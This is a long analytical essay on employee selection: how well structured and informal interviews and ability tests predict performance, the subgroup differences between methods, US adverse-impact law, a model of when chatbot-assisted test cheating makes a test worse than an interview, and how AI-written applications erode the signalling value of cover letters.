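In-person interviews may also deter cheats. *Why HR Is Returning to the In-Person Interview*, from the American employers' association ASE, relays a report that fraudulent candidates often withdraw when an employer asks to meet them. But withdrawals are poor evidence of fraud, because honest applicants also withdraw if they cannot get a day off work or have a better offer nearer home.

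### How well interviews and tests predict performance

For most of the past three decades, personnel psychologists relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which gave ability tests and structured interviews the same predictive validity, .51. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that their 2022 re-analysis produced lower figures mainly because earlier reviewers had applied a statistical correction too widely.

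The correction deals with a real problem. Researchers can measure job performance only among people who have the job. If a company hires only applicants with high test scores, its employees' scores fall within a narrow band, and differences within that band do not predict much. The correlation between test scores and job performance is therefore lower among employees than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. A standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among employees and how much narrower the employees' scores are. If the correlation among employees is .25 and their scores are two-thirds as spread out as the applicants' scores, the formula gives .36.

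The size of the correction should depend on the study's design. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later compare their scores with their job performance. In a concurrent study, they give the test to current employees, whom the company usually hired without it. Those employees' scores may be almost as spread out as applicants' scores. If they are 95% as spread out, the formula raises a correlation of .25 only to .26.

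Reviewers could measure the narrowing only in predictive studies, since concurrent studies have no applicants to compare with. They corrected every study by the average narrowing in the predictive ones, although about 80% of the studies were concurrent. In the example above, they would have reported .36 when the right answer was .26. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction wherever they had no sound basis for estimating its size. They still corrected for the unreliability of supervisors' performance ratings.

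The table gives the old and new estimates and the Black–White subgroup difference (*d*) that Sackett and colleagues list for each method. The last column is calculated from *d*, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both groups and a pass mark that 30% of white applicants reach.

| Method | Predictive validity, 1998 review | Predictive validity, Sackett and colleagues | Black–White difference (*d*) | Share of Black applicants who pass |
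|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 0.23 | 23% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 0.54 | 14% |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | .54 | .33 | 0.67 | 12% |
| Ability test | .51 | .31 | 0.79 | 9% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 0.32 | 20% |

The unstructured interview is the weakest predictor of the five in both reviews. At a validity of .19, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker about 56% of the time, compared with about 64% at a validity of .42.

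Validity varies widely around those averages. Sackett and colleagues describe the validity of structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24", a range that covers the middle 80% of settings. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview predicts no better than an average unstructured one. Shortcuts in design are probably one reason, since an employer can ask every candidate the same poor questions. For unstructured interviews, the bottom of the range is just below zero.

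### The dispute over ability tests

How much the insurance company lost by dropping its test depends on how good the test was, and researchers still disagree about that. Oh, Le and Roth replied to the 2022 re-analysis that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept that it can, but only if the employer hired its staff using a measure that correlated above about .70 with the test and accepted no more than one applicant in ten. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions.

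Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that the new estimate rests on confusing the test with the ability. A company that has never used a test still selects people for reasoning when it asks for a degree or holds an interview, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. Employees would therefore be more alike in ability than applicants, however they were hired. He adds that the 1998 estimate was for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new one mixes jobs of all kinds, and ability matters more in complex work.

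The argument about indirect selection is plausible, but it shows only that some restriction exists. The dispute is about how much, and Kulikowski gives no estimate. His objection about job complexity is harder to dismiss. An employer hiring actuaries should probably not rely on an average that includes warehouse jobs.

Newer data have lowered the estimate again. Griebe and colleagues found that the data behind the 1998 figure were all at least fifty years old. In 113 studies from this century, they found an average correlation of .16 before corrections and .23 after. They suggest that the manufacturing jobs that dominated the old data depended more on reasoning than modern jobs in which getting on with a team is part of good performance.

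The argument continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh and three colleagues, supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions. But the dispute matters less for the return to interviews than its intensity suggests. Replacing an ability test with an unstructured interview lowers predictive validity by .13 on the 1998 figures and by .12 on Sackett's. Griebe's estimate reduces the loss to .04, although this compares a modern figure for tests with an older one for interviews. On all three estimates, the ability test is the better predictor.

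The insurance company was hiring trainees, so it may have given up more than the averages imply. Sackett and colleagues still regard ability as the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, because it predicts learning especially well. A structured interview might not have recovered all of the loss, because the researchers cannot tell whether such interviews work as well for inexperienced applicants, who have no past work to describe.

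Employers that already use several good methods lose less by dropping an ability test. Sackett and colleagues modelled a combination of six methods, including an ability test, structured interviews, integrity tests and questionnaires about people's backgrounds. On the older estimates, leaving out the ability test lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46. On the new ones, it fell only from .61 to .56. An employer worried about chatbots could therefore drop an online reasoning test and lose little validity if it already used the other methods and they were secure, but an employer with only a test and a manager's impression could not.

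### Why informal interviews predict poorly

Asking each applicant different questions lowers reliability, and therefore predictive validity. The interviewer also decides on the spot which remarks matter, so two managers may give the same answer different weight. Kulikowski lists several common biases that make these judgements less accurate. One good quality can raise the manager's opinion of all the others, and a manager who forms a view early may ask questions that confirm it.

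Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, tested whether people notice when an interview tells them nothing. Students predicted two fellow students' grades for a semester, using useful information such as earlier grades for both and an interview with one. In one version of the experiment, the interviewee secretly chose answers by a random system, so the conversation contained no real information. The interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as after a genuine conversation.

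Interviewing also made the students' predictions worse. Earlier grades were a good guide, but the students gave them less weight once they had formed a vivid personal impression. In a further study, participants thought that even a random interview would be better than none. These were students predicting grades, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced managers. Still, the result should worry an employer that shows a manager test scores and then lets the manager overrule them because of a personal impression.

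Research on judgement also suggests remedies. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites a recommendation by Highhouse and Brooks that employers split the decision into separate judgements, agree on standards beforehand and combine the ratings of several people who have not conferred. Employers can do all of this in a meeting room, whatever technology the applicant might use.

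### Bias, and how far structure reduces it

The Black–White difference in the table is less than half as large for informal interviews as for ability tests, which may surprise readers who expect informal interviews to let prejudice in. If the insurance company's results matched these averages, its switch to a chat would have narrowed the racial gap in its pass rates.

A small difference does not show that a method is fair, though. Random variation widens the spread of scores without moving the group averages apart, so it lowers *d* as well as predictive validity. A lottery, for example, has a *d* of zero. The unstructured interview has a larger group difference than the structured interview despite having less than half its predictive validity. Something other than the ability to do the job is probably contributing to the ratings, although the averages come from different sets of studies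 and cannot establish that by themselves.

The figures for interviews may also be too low. Employers usually interview only people who have passed an earlier screen, and these people differ less from each other than applicants in the whole pool do. Roth and colleagues raised this problem for structured interviews in 2002. It matters more now because an employer that drops its online test may be interviewing people screened only by CV.

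Prejudice can affect an interview at several points. A manager may talk more warmly to someone from a similar background and so get better answers from her, or may give the same answer a lower rating when it comes in an unfamiliar accent. Fixed questions mainly help with unequal conversations, and a rating scale helps with unequal marking. Neither controls what happens before the formal questions start. Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) found that interviewers' impressions from the opening small talk were related to their ratings at the end of a structured interview. Those impressions may be partly accurate, since someone who speaks clearly in small talk probably speaks clearly about other things.

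The most reassuring evidence on interviewer bias comes from McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), who studied nearly 20,000 applicants for managerial jobs at a very large employer. They found essentially no tendency for interviewers to favour applicants of their own race or sex. However, all the interviews were highly structured, so the study cannot show how much worse informal ones would have been. A company that structures its interviews this carefully may also train its interviewers unusually well.

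Kulikowski doubts that structuring interviews is enough. He accepts that it reduces bias, but thinks that an applicant who expects discrimination is better off with a standardised test, which a computer scores without information about who she is. He adds that dropping tests may favour self-confident people over able ones, because people judge their own abilities poorly. He presents no new data for this. His remedy also has a drawback, because the table shows that far fewer Black applicants would pass an ability test than a structured interview at the same pass mark. An applicant's best choice depends on whether she is more likely to lose marks to an interviewer's prejudice or to the test, and she cannot learn that from group averages.

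Face-to-face interviews also prevent applicants from using AI to hide traits that could expose them to bias. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 36% of US job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in a video interview. Of those, 37%, or roughly one in eight of all job seekers surveyed, had done so to hide their physical appearance or identity traits. An employer may reasonably call this deception, but some of these applicants were presumably trying to avoid the bias that interview research describes.

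### Are employers giving up structure?

The announcements by Google, Cisco and McKinsey are about where interviews take place, and an interview can be moved without becoming less structured. The worry is that employers in a hurry will do what the insurance company did. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. The surveys asked employers whether they had added or moved interviews, but not whether they had written down the questions.

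The closest evidence is a survey in *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) of 24 people who hire software engineers in ten countries. These employers are moving towards live tasks that they can watch and open-ended problems that are hard for AI. They can still use set questions and a scoring scale with both, but open-ended problems are harder to score consistently because good answers can differ widely. The sample is small and was recruited through professional networks, so it cannot show what employers in general do. Software companies also relied unusually heavily on live problem-solving long before chatbots.

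The surveys suggest that employers more often add interviews to tests than replace tests with them, which makes the loss smaller. Suppose a company averages scores from an ability test taken honestly, with a validity of .31, and an informal interview, with a validity of .19. If the two sets of scores correlate at .20, the average has a validity of about .32, barely higher than the test alone. Now suppose the company averages the informal interview with a structured one that has a validity of .42. If these correlate at .30, the combined validity is about .38, so the company has paid for an extra interview that makes its choices slightly worse.

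In practice a final interview often works as a veto, which gives it more influence than if it counted for half of a candidate's average score. If the head of department can reject anyone, a company with excellent structured assessments may still make its last and most important cut based on an impression.

An added interview also comes too late to undo some of the damage from cheating. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, says that only five in 100 applications reach an interview. If applicants with AI-polished answers take four of those five places, an in-person interview can reject them but cannot bring back the honest applicants they displaced. Chait uses the figure to promote AI interviews, which his company sells, but the arithmetic is the same whoever does the interviewing. Employers' suspicions can also exclude honest applicants. According to Kitson, 89% of the British and Irish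 respondents believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-generated.

### The cost of turning up

Applicants generally seem to like meeting employers in person. Gartner found that 62% of candidates would be more likely to apply for a job that required in-person interviews, and Shibu cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of more than 2,000 US adults preferred such interviews to phone or video ones. But these surveys measured preferences, and the people whom travel would exclude are probably in the minority. Research on who drops out when employers require a visit would be more useful, but it seems to be lacking.

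An interview that takes forty minutes by video can take most of a day if it is held in person in a city two hours away, and the applicant may also need a train fare, unpaid leave and childcare. People with secure jobs and savings can manage this more easily than people who urgently need the work. Applicants with mobility impairments, chronic fatigue or weakened immune systems may find the journey harder than the job, particularly if the job is remote. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled applicants, which can include a video interview, but applicants have to ask for one and so reveal a disability to the people who will assess them.

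Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched while coding live raised candidates' stress and lowered their technical performance. Another study, with only 11 participants, found signs of greater mental strain when people solved problems at a whiteboard than on paper. Nerves make an interview less valid unless the job involves performing in front of people. Applicants who have had little chance to practise will probably suffer most, and candidates in another study that Romaniuk cites had rarely practised under realistic conditions.

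In his own survey, 911 people from online software communities rated hiring in four periods since 2005, and they remembered interviews taking more time and becoming more burdensome. This is weak evidence because it relies on memories of twenty years of hiring, and because every respondent gave the same rating to four supposedly separate aspects of each period, which suggests that many answered quickly. Even so, extra interviews add to the burden, and Kitson reports that shortlisted applicants already wait 19 days on average for a first interview.

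Employers can remove much of this cost by paying for travel and leaving the in-person meeting until the final stage, when few applicants remain. But a meeting at that stage protects only the last decision from cheating, so an employer that wants to keep cheats off its shortlist has to make many more people travel.

### The legal position in the United States

An employer that replaces a test with an informal interview is still subject to the law on testing. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines define a selection procedure broadly enough to include informal interviews, and the Supreme Court took a similar view of the statute itself in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had applied for four promotions and lost each to a white applicant. The bank had no formal criteria and left the decisions to its supervisors' judgement. The Court held that she could challenge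 such subjective decisions for their adverse impact, without proving intent to discriminate. It reasoned that an employer could otherwise shield a discriminatory test simply by adding an interview to it.

Congress wrote the rules for disparate-impact cases into Title VII in 1991. A claimant has to identify the practice that causes the unequal results, or show that the parts of the process cannot be separated. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. An employer whose managers kept no interview questions, scores or notes will struggle to prove this. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally useful method with less adverse impact.

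Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing adverse impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based on adverse impact alone. Private claimants can still sue, but large cases over subjective decisions are difficult. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, partly because leaving pay and promotion to local managers did not amount to one common practice that had harmed them all. An informal hiring process may therefore rarely be challenged, even if it would be hard to defend.

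Falling back on interviews does not affect claims of intentional discrimination. A rejected applicant who says the manager disliked her race or religion does not need statistics about pass rates. An employer that scored everyone's answers to the same questions has much better evidence to defend itself than one that did not.

If a Black applicant challenged the insurance company's informal interview, the old test would not help her as an alternative, because tests of that kind produce larger racial gaps on average. She could propose a structured interview, which on Sackett's averages predicts performance more than twice as well as an informal one, with a smaller group difference. The company would then have to explain why its managers could not ask everyone the same questions.

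## When does a test with cheaters still beat an interview?

An ability test taken honestly has an average predictive validity of about .31, compared with .19 for an informal interview. Cheating lowers the test's validity, so beyond some level of cheating the interview becomes the better choice. To find that level, an employer has to work out how validity affects the quality of the people it hires.

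### The performance-gain formula

Personnel psychologists do this with a short formula:

expected performance of hires = predictive validity × average standard score of those hired

A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone scores above the average applicant. Performance in the formula is also in standard deviations, and 0 is the average an employer would get by hiring at random. If scores and performance have a straight-line relationship, an applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on a test with a validity of .31 will, on average, perform .31 standard deviations above average. The formula averages this predicted performance over everyone hired.

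The average score of the hires rises as the employer accepts a smaller share of applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 60% of applicants average 0.64, the top half 0.80 and the top tenth 1.75. An ability test taken without cheating therefore yields gains of .20, .25 and .54 respectively. Zeidner and Johnson (1989), in *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*, trace this reasoning to an equation that Hubert Brogden published in 1949. Brogden thought psychologists had worked hard on validity but given too little attention to the share of applicants accepted.

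*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* also works out the gain in money, using the example of an employer that assesses 500 applicants with a combination of methods that has a validity of .42, and hires the top 100. The hires' average standard score is 1.40, so they should perform .59 standard deviations above average. If a standard deviation of performance is worth 60,000 per person and each assessment costs 1,000, the hires' extra work is worth about 3.5 million and the assessments cost half a million.

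The formula assumes that the employer hires from the top of the list and that everyone accepts the offer. If applicants reject half of the offers, an employer that planned to hire one in ten applicants has to make offers to one in five, and the gain from a test without cheating falls from .54 to .43.

### Making up for cheating with more applicants

An online test that attracts more applicants might produce better hires even if some of them cheat, because the employer can be more selective. Richard Landers and Paul Sackett tested this idea in a simulation published in 2012. Fradera (2013), in *Do test cheats matter if you test enough people?*, illustrates it with an employer that needs ten people for final interviews. If online testing raises the number of applicants from 20 to 50, the employer can take the top fifth instead of the top half. A cheat who belongs at the 62nd percentile might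 then get through by scoring at the 82nd, but she is still better than some of the people the employer would have accepted from the smaller pool.

In the simulation, cheating raised an applicant's score by half or one standard deviation. The share of cheaters ranged from zero to 100%, and the correlation between ability and cheating ranged from 0 to −.75, so in some versions weaker applicants cheated more. When the employer hired the top half of an honest pool, the hires averaged .24. Fradera calls this a genuine ability score, but Landers describes it as job performance in a post on his blog NeoAcademic, *Even If Job Applicants Cheat, Online Testing May Still Increase Job Performance*. The formula supports Landers, since the top half's average score of 0.80 multiplied by a validity of .30 gives .24.

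Under mild assumptions, a larger pool made up for a great deal of cheating. When cheating had a modest effect and was only weakly related to ability, doubling the pool kept performance at .24 even if 70% of applicants cheated, and raised it to .31 if 30% did. The figures on Landers's blog must come from harsher assumptions. In those figures, doubling the pool raised performance to .32 when 10% cheated, but when half cheated, performance was about 46% lower than the original .24. Under some conditions the hires were worse than people picked at random. That can happen if weak applicants cheat more than strong ones, because many of the highest scorers are then below average in ability.

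An employer whose test has been online for years already has the larger pool, so it cannot use this remedy again. The remedy also works only if the additional applicants are as good as the earlier ones. Greater selectivity increases adverse impact. At the average Black–White difference for ability tests, if half of white applicants pass, about 21% of Black applicants do, and if the pass mark is raised so that a quarter of white applicants pass, only about 7% of Black applicants do.

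Another difficulty is that the simulated cheats got a bonus on top of their own ability. Able cheats still outscored weak ones, and if everyone had cheated by the same amount, the ranking would not have changed. This fits someone who looks up a few answers, but an applicant who copies every answer from a chatbot gets the chatbot's score instead of her own.

### When the chatbot takes the test

A simple model illustrates what copying does. Its assumptions are invented, apart from the validities, which are averages calculated in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Honest applicants' scores have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of .31 with later performance. A share *c* of applicants cheat. Their scores average 1.5 and vary as much as the honest scores, but are unrelated to their ability. On average,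 cheats do their jobs as well as honest applicants. The 1.5 is close to the gain of about 1.6 standard deviations that GPT-4 could have given an average applicant on a verbal test in 2023.

The validity of the mixed scores follows in two steps. Only honest scores carry information about performance, so the covariance between score and performance falls from .31 to (1 − *c*) × .31. Meanwhile the gap between cheats and honest applicants spreads the scores out, and their variance rises from 1 to 1 + 1.5² × *c*(1 − *c*). Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the scores gives:

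validity = (1 − *c*) × .31 / √(1 + 2.25*c*(1 − *c*))

The test's validity is .25 when 10% of applicants cheat and .21 when 20% do. It falls to .19, the same as the informal interview's, when about 26% cheat. On validity alone, the test is therefore the better choice for an employer until roughly a quarter of applicants cheat.

This advice can be badly wrong. If a company has 1,000 applicants for 100 vacancies and 20% of the applicants cheat, it hires everyone who scores above 1.84. About 37% of the 200 cheats reach that mark, but only 3.3% of the 800 honest applicants do. The company therefore hires about 74 cheats and 26 honest people, although it would have hired 80 of the honest applicants if nobody had cheated. The 100 hires perform .18 standard deviations above average, compared with .33 if the company had chosen by informal interview and .54 with a clean test.

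With a validity of .21, the company would have expected .37. The formula fails because scores and performance no longer have a straight-line relationship. About 27% of applicants who score 1 are cheats, and the group's expected performance is .23. About 88% of those who score 3 are cheats, and their expected performance is only .11. A correlation summarises the whole range of scores, but a selective employer hires from the top, where the cheats are concentrated.

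The table repeats the calculation for other levels of selectivity. The last column gives the share of cheats at which the test and the informal interview produce equally good hires.

| Share of applicants accepted | Honest test | Test with 20% cheating | Informal interview | Break-even share of cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | .20 | .16 | .12 | 39% |
| 1 in 2 | .25 | .19 | .15 | 32% |
| 1 in 4 | .39 | .23 | .24 | 18% |
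| 1 in 10 | .54 | .18 | .33 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | .64 | .14 | .39 | 6% |

Once a fifth of applicants copy their answers, becoming more selective eventually makes the hires worse, so a larger pool does not offset the cheating, although it did in Landers and Sackett's milder conditions. Survey estimates of the share of applicants who use AI on such tests range from under 3% to nearly a third. If 3% cheat, an employer that accepts one in ten applicants still gets .47 from the test, well above the interview's .33, although about one hire in six has cheated. If a third cheat, the test beats the interview only when the employer accepts more than half of its applicants.

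### Using the test to reject, not to choose

A contaminated test is much more useful for removing the weakest applicants than for finding the best. If the company with 20% cheating rejects only the bottom 40%, the people who remain average .16, compared with .12 if it makes the same cut by informal interview and .20 with a clean test. Nearly all of the cheaters get through, but many of them would have passed honestly. This use fits a rule of good practice reported by Fradera, that an employer should not set the pass mark on a single test above the 40th percentile without evidence such as its own validity study.

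Most employers use several stages anyway. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *5.8 Criteria for Interviews* advises managers to screen first for what is easy to assess and leave expensive methods until later. Suppose the company uses its test to remove the bottom 40%, interviews the other 600 applicants informally and face to face, and hires the best 100. If interview ratings and test scores were unrelated, the hires would average .45. But Sackett and colleagues cite a correlation of .38 between ability and unstructured interviews, which lowers the average to about .39. That is still better than interviewing all 1,000 applicants informally and ignoring the test.

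The order and weight of the stages also affect which groups get hired. *Multi-stage selection strategies* compared 14 ways of using two valid predictors with different subgroup differences, and found that they led to markedly different levels of job performance and minority hiring. *Predicting adverse impact and multistage mean criterion performance in selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) offers a method for designing the stages that considers cost, quality and diversity together. Neither approach was designed for tests with cheaters, but an employer could apply both by using lower validities for the online stage.

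A theoretical paper, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), also favours giving less weight to anything applicants can manipulate. It models an employer that sees applicants' qualifications and work history but has to rely on their own reports for other qualities. The more that equally qualified applicants differ in their skill at manipulating reports, the closer the best hiring rule comes to ignoring the reports. "Best" here takes into account what applicants spend on manipulation, so the rule is not simply the most profitable one for the employer. The paper's simpler scheme still uses reports. The employer accepts people with strong records directly, then uses reports to give a second chance to some of those it would otherwise reject.

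### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that cheaters are as good at the job as everyone else. The job-fit scores that Robie and colleagues analysed are consistent with this, but only for applicants who admitted using AI. People who cheat on a test may also cut corners at work. If cheaters performed 0.3 standard deviations worse than honest applicants, the company hiring one in ten would do barely better than by drawing names at random. But some people who use a chatbot well on a test may also use it well in the job. Their scores would then contain some useful information, and the model would underestimate the test's value.

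The results also depend on how much cheats' scores vary. If all cheats scored 1.5, the best honest applicants would outrank them, and the company hiring one in ten would get .32 instead of .18. But if chatbots answered every question correctly, the 200 cheats would fill all 100 places, and the test would be no better than choosing at random. Rejecting the bottom 40% would still give .16 in either case, so the value of using the test this way depends much less on how good chatbots become.

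The test's validity may also be lower than .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) estimates it at .22 for this century, close to the estimate by Griebe and colleagues. If that is right and the older figure of .19 still holds for the informal interview, the break-even point for an employer accepting one in ten applicants drops from 10% to about 3%.

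Interviews are also open to coaching and cheating. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills* cites an analysis of nearly 20,000 interviews by Fabric, an AI interview platform, in which 38.5% of candidates showed signs of cheating. Fabric has an interest in a high figure, and signs of cheating are not proof. But if 20% of candidates cheated in a video interview as effectively as on the test, an employer accepting one in ten would get .11 from the interview and .18 from the test. The interview's advantage therefore depends on holding it in person, or at least on keeping chatbots out.

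A structured interview would serve the company better than either. With a validity of .42 and one applicant in ten accepted, the average hire would be expected to perform .74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with .54 for the test even if nobody cheated. But the interview takes much more staff time. Two managers who each spend an hour on every one of 1,000 applicants would need 2,000 hours, while an online test needs hardly any.

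Whether that is too expensive depends on the job. Zeidner and Johnson value a standard deviation of performance at 40% of salary, which they consider conservative. For a $50,000 job, that is $20,000 a year. Compared with a clean test, structured interviews would add about $3,900 to the value of each hire's work in the first year. Since the company interviews ten people for each hire, the interviews cover their extra cost within that year if each costs at most about $390 more than a test. Compared with the test that 20% cheat on, the limit is about $1,100 per interview.

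The company can also save many of those hours by keeping the contaminated test as a first screen. If it rejects the bottom 40% and gives structured interviews to the other 600 applicants, its hires average about .75, as good as if it had interviewed everyone. This calculation assumes the correlation of .30 between ability and structured interviews that Sackett and colleagues cite. The company could also give a verification test, a short supervised retest, to the people it is about to hire, to catch some of the cheats the interviews missed.

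## What do selectors rely on once AI can write applications?

In the calculations so far, employers tested or interviewed everyone who applied. Many real employers cannot afford that, so they first reject some applicants on the basis of their written applications. Universities that ask for personal essays do much the same. A chatbot can now write a good letter or essay in seconds, and readers who stop trusting the writing will give more weight to other parts of the application.

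### Why a letter carried information

Suppose Marta and Colin apply for the insurance company's trainee post, and only Marta would be good at the job. She can write a letter connecting her experience to the advertisement in one evening, because she understands what claims handlers do. Colin would need four evenings to write one. Each would give up at most two evenings for an interview, so Marta writes the tailored letter and Colin sends the general one he sends to everybody. A recruiter who invites whoever wrote the tailored letter will choose Marta.

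Economists call such a letter a signal, an observable thing that separates able applicants from less able ones, often because the able can produce it with less effort. The theory comes from a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, whose main example was education. The letter can work as a signal even if it has no other use, because the interview is worth the time the letter takes Marta but not the longer time it would take Colin. If it took each of them one evening, both would write it and it would not help the recruiter tell them apart.

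Chatbots let every applicant produce a tailored letter in five minutes. A recruiter with one interview slot now has to guess, and picks Marta half the time instead of every time. Her letter is as good as before but no longer distinguishes her, and she still has to send it because a careless letter would count against her. Judd Kessler, an economist writing in Knowledge at Wharton, says the tailored letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

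### Freelancer.com before and after

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job and understood its purpose. The other four, which counted half as much, measured general qualities such as clear English. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

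Because every application included a price, Galdin and Silbert could express the value of a good proposal in dollars. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs where the winning price averaged $113. In spring and summer 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15.

Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal (the average was a minute and a half) wrote more tailored ones, and when hired they were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period, proposals' scores no longer predicted how the job went, even though the scores varied more than before.

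To estimate the effect on who gets work, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals, so that simulated employers saw only prices and facts such as a worker's country and past ratings. These employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge slightly more, and without proposals they could not show why they were worth it. Winning prices fell by about 5%. Employers as a group lost nothing, because lower prices made up for the weaker work, so the loss fell on workers.

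These figures depend on a strong assumption about workers' ability, which nobody measured directly. The model infers it from their prices and the time they spent on proposals. If quick writers are sometimes good programmers, the simulation overstates the damage. The simulation also removes the signal from proposals, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. If much weaker workers were winning jobs, one would expect the share of jobs completed to fall, but it hardly changed between the two periods. However, AI may have helped weak programmers to finish.

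In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website around 19 April 2023, when it launched a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Their data covered 5.8 million applications, and they measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a proposal matched those in the advertisement. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations, and weaker writers gained most. Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of the click.

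After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer opening a private chat with the applicant) fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Workers who didn't use the tool suffered too, because employers could not tell who had used it. The link with callbacks fell by 36% for their proposals and by 70% for proposals written with the tool. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than those who had not.

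The evidence is stronger for the letters than for employers' judgement. Members without the tool offer a rough comparison for workers' letters, but there is no second website to offer one for employers' judgement. GPT-4 had also come out a month before the tool. Still, the fall began in the first month and persisted, and AI would be the cause whether the fall came from GPT-4 or the website's tool. The two studies agree closely, but they are less independent than they look because they share a website and an AI tool.

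### Letters in experiments

Freelancer's records can't show how good the rejected applicants were. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided this problem in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* by recruiting writers whose backgrounds they knew. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, some in a field where they had worked and some in a field where they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing, who knew whether each writer had been allowed to use ChatGPT, estimated how likely the writer was to have the relevant experience.

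ChatGPT raised the readers' errors by 4% to 9%. Their average estimate stayed at 45%, so they had not become more gullible. The pitches resembled each other more, which made it harder for readers to tell the writers apart. Readers were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research, and in a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often preferred interviews as the alternative.

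The loss is small. The average squared gap between readers' estimates and the truth, where 0 is perfect, rose from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Both scores are worse than the 0.25 readers would have got by ignoring the pitches and answering "fifty-fifty" every time. The human-written pitches did contain some information, because readers gave the experienced writers somewhat higher ratings, but readers were too sure of their guesses to benefit from it.

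The study found the opposite effect for writers from countries where English is not a main language. ChatGPT helped those with real experience more than those without it, and readers' judgements probably became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know an industry have the English vocabulary to guide the chatbot even if their general English is weak. ChatGPT may have removed an irrelevant influence on the score, as a bilingual dictionary might in a history exam.

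*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports a more realistic test at two Dutch universities in spring 2024. The researchers gave 137 students an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, some with ChatGPT and some without. Two recruiters from the chosen company marked each letter without knowing about the experiment. ChatGPT improved the letters by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs, and the weakest letters improved most. It did not noticeably raise the chance of an interview. Recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT had little effect on either.

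With 137 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which current models far surpass, so selectors may no longer be able to rely on the paragraph about motivation. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the letters. Those who knew which letters had AI help favoured the best of the unaided ones. Recruiters who had to guess identified AI-assisted letters no better than chance, so in ordinary hiring they cannot reward an applicant for writing without AI.

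### Track records and personal contacts

On Freelancer.com, employers could rely on past reviews. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the AI tool arrived, though the link with final offers did not change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation one standard deviation higher was once worth as much to a worker as cutting their price by $28. By 2024 it was worth as much as a $46 cut. The timing and the comparison with proposals are fairly good evidence that AI caused at least part of this shift.

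The shift towards reputation is reasonable, since reputation predicted five-star work in both periods. But workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that Galdin and Silbert's model infers, so reviews are a poor substitute for what a proposal could show.

Newcomers have no reviews, and even before ChatGPT, employers on the site would pay about $87 more for a highly rated worker than for an otherwise similar one with no previous jobs there, which is most of the price of a typical job. After ChatGPT, reviews became more important while newcomers' share of applications rose from 13% to 21%. The same estimates show a gap of about $75 between European and South Asian workers. This may reflect prejudice or real differences that proposals do not reveal, and the model cannot separate the two. When the simulation removed proposals,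 hiring rates changed much less between such groups than between ability levels. That is mildly reassuring, but the simulation kept employers' preference for reputation fixed, while in practice it grew.

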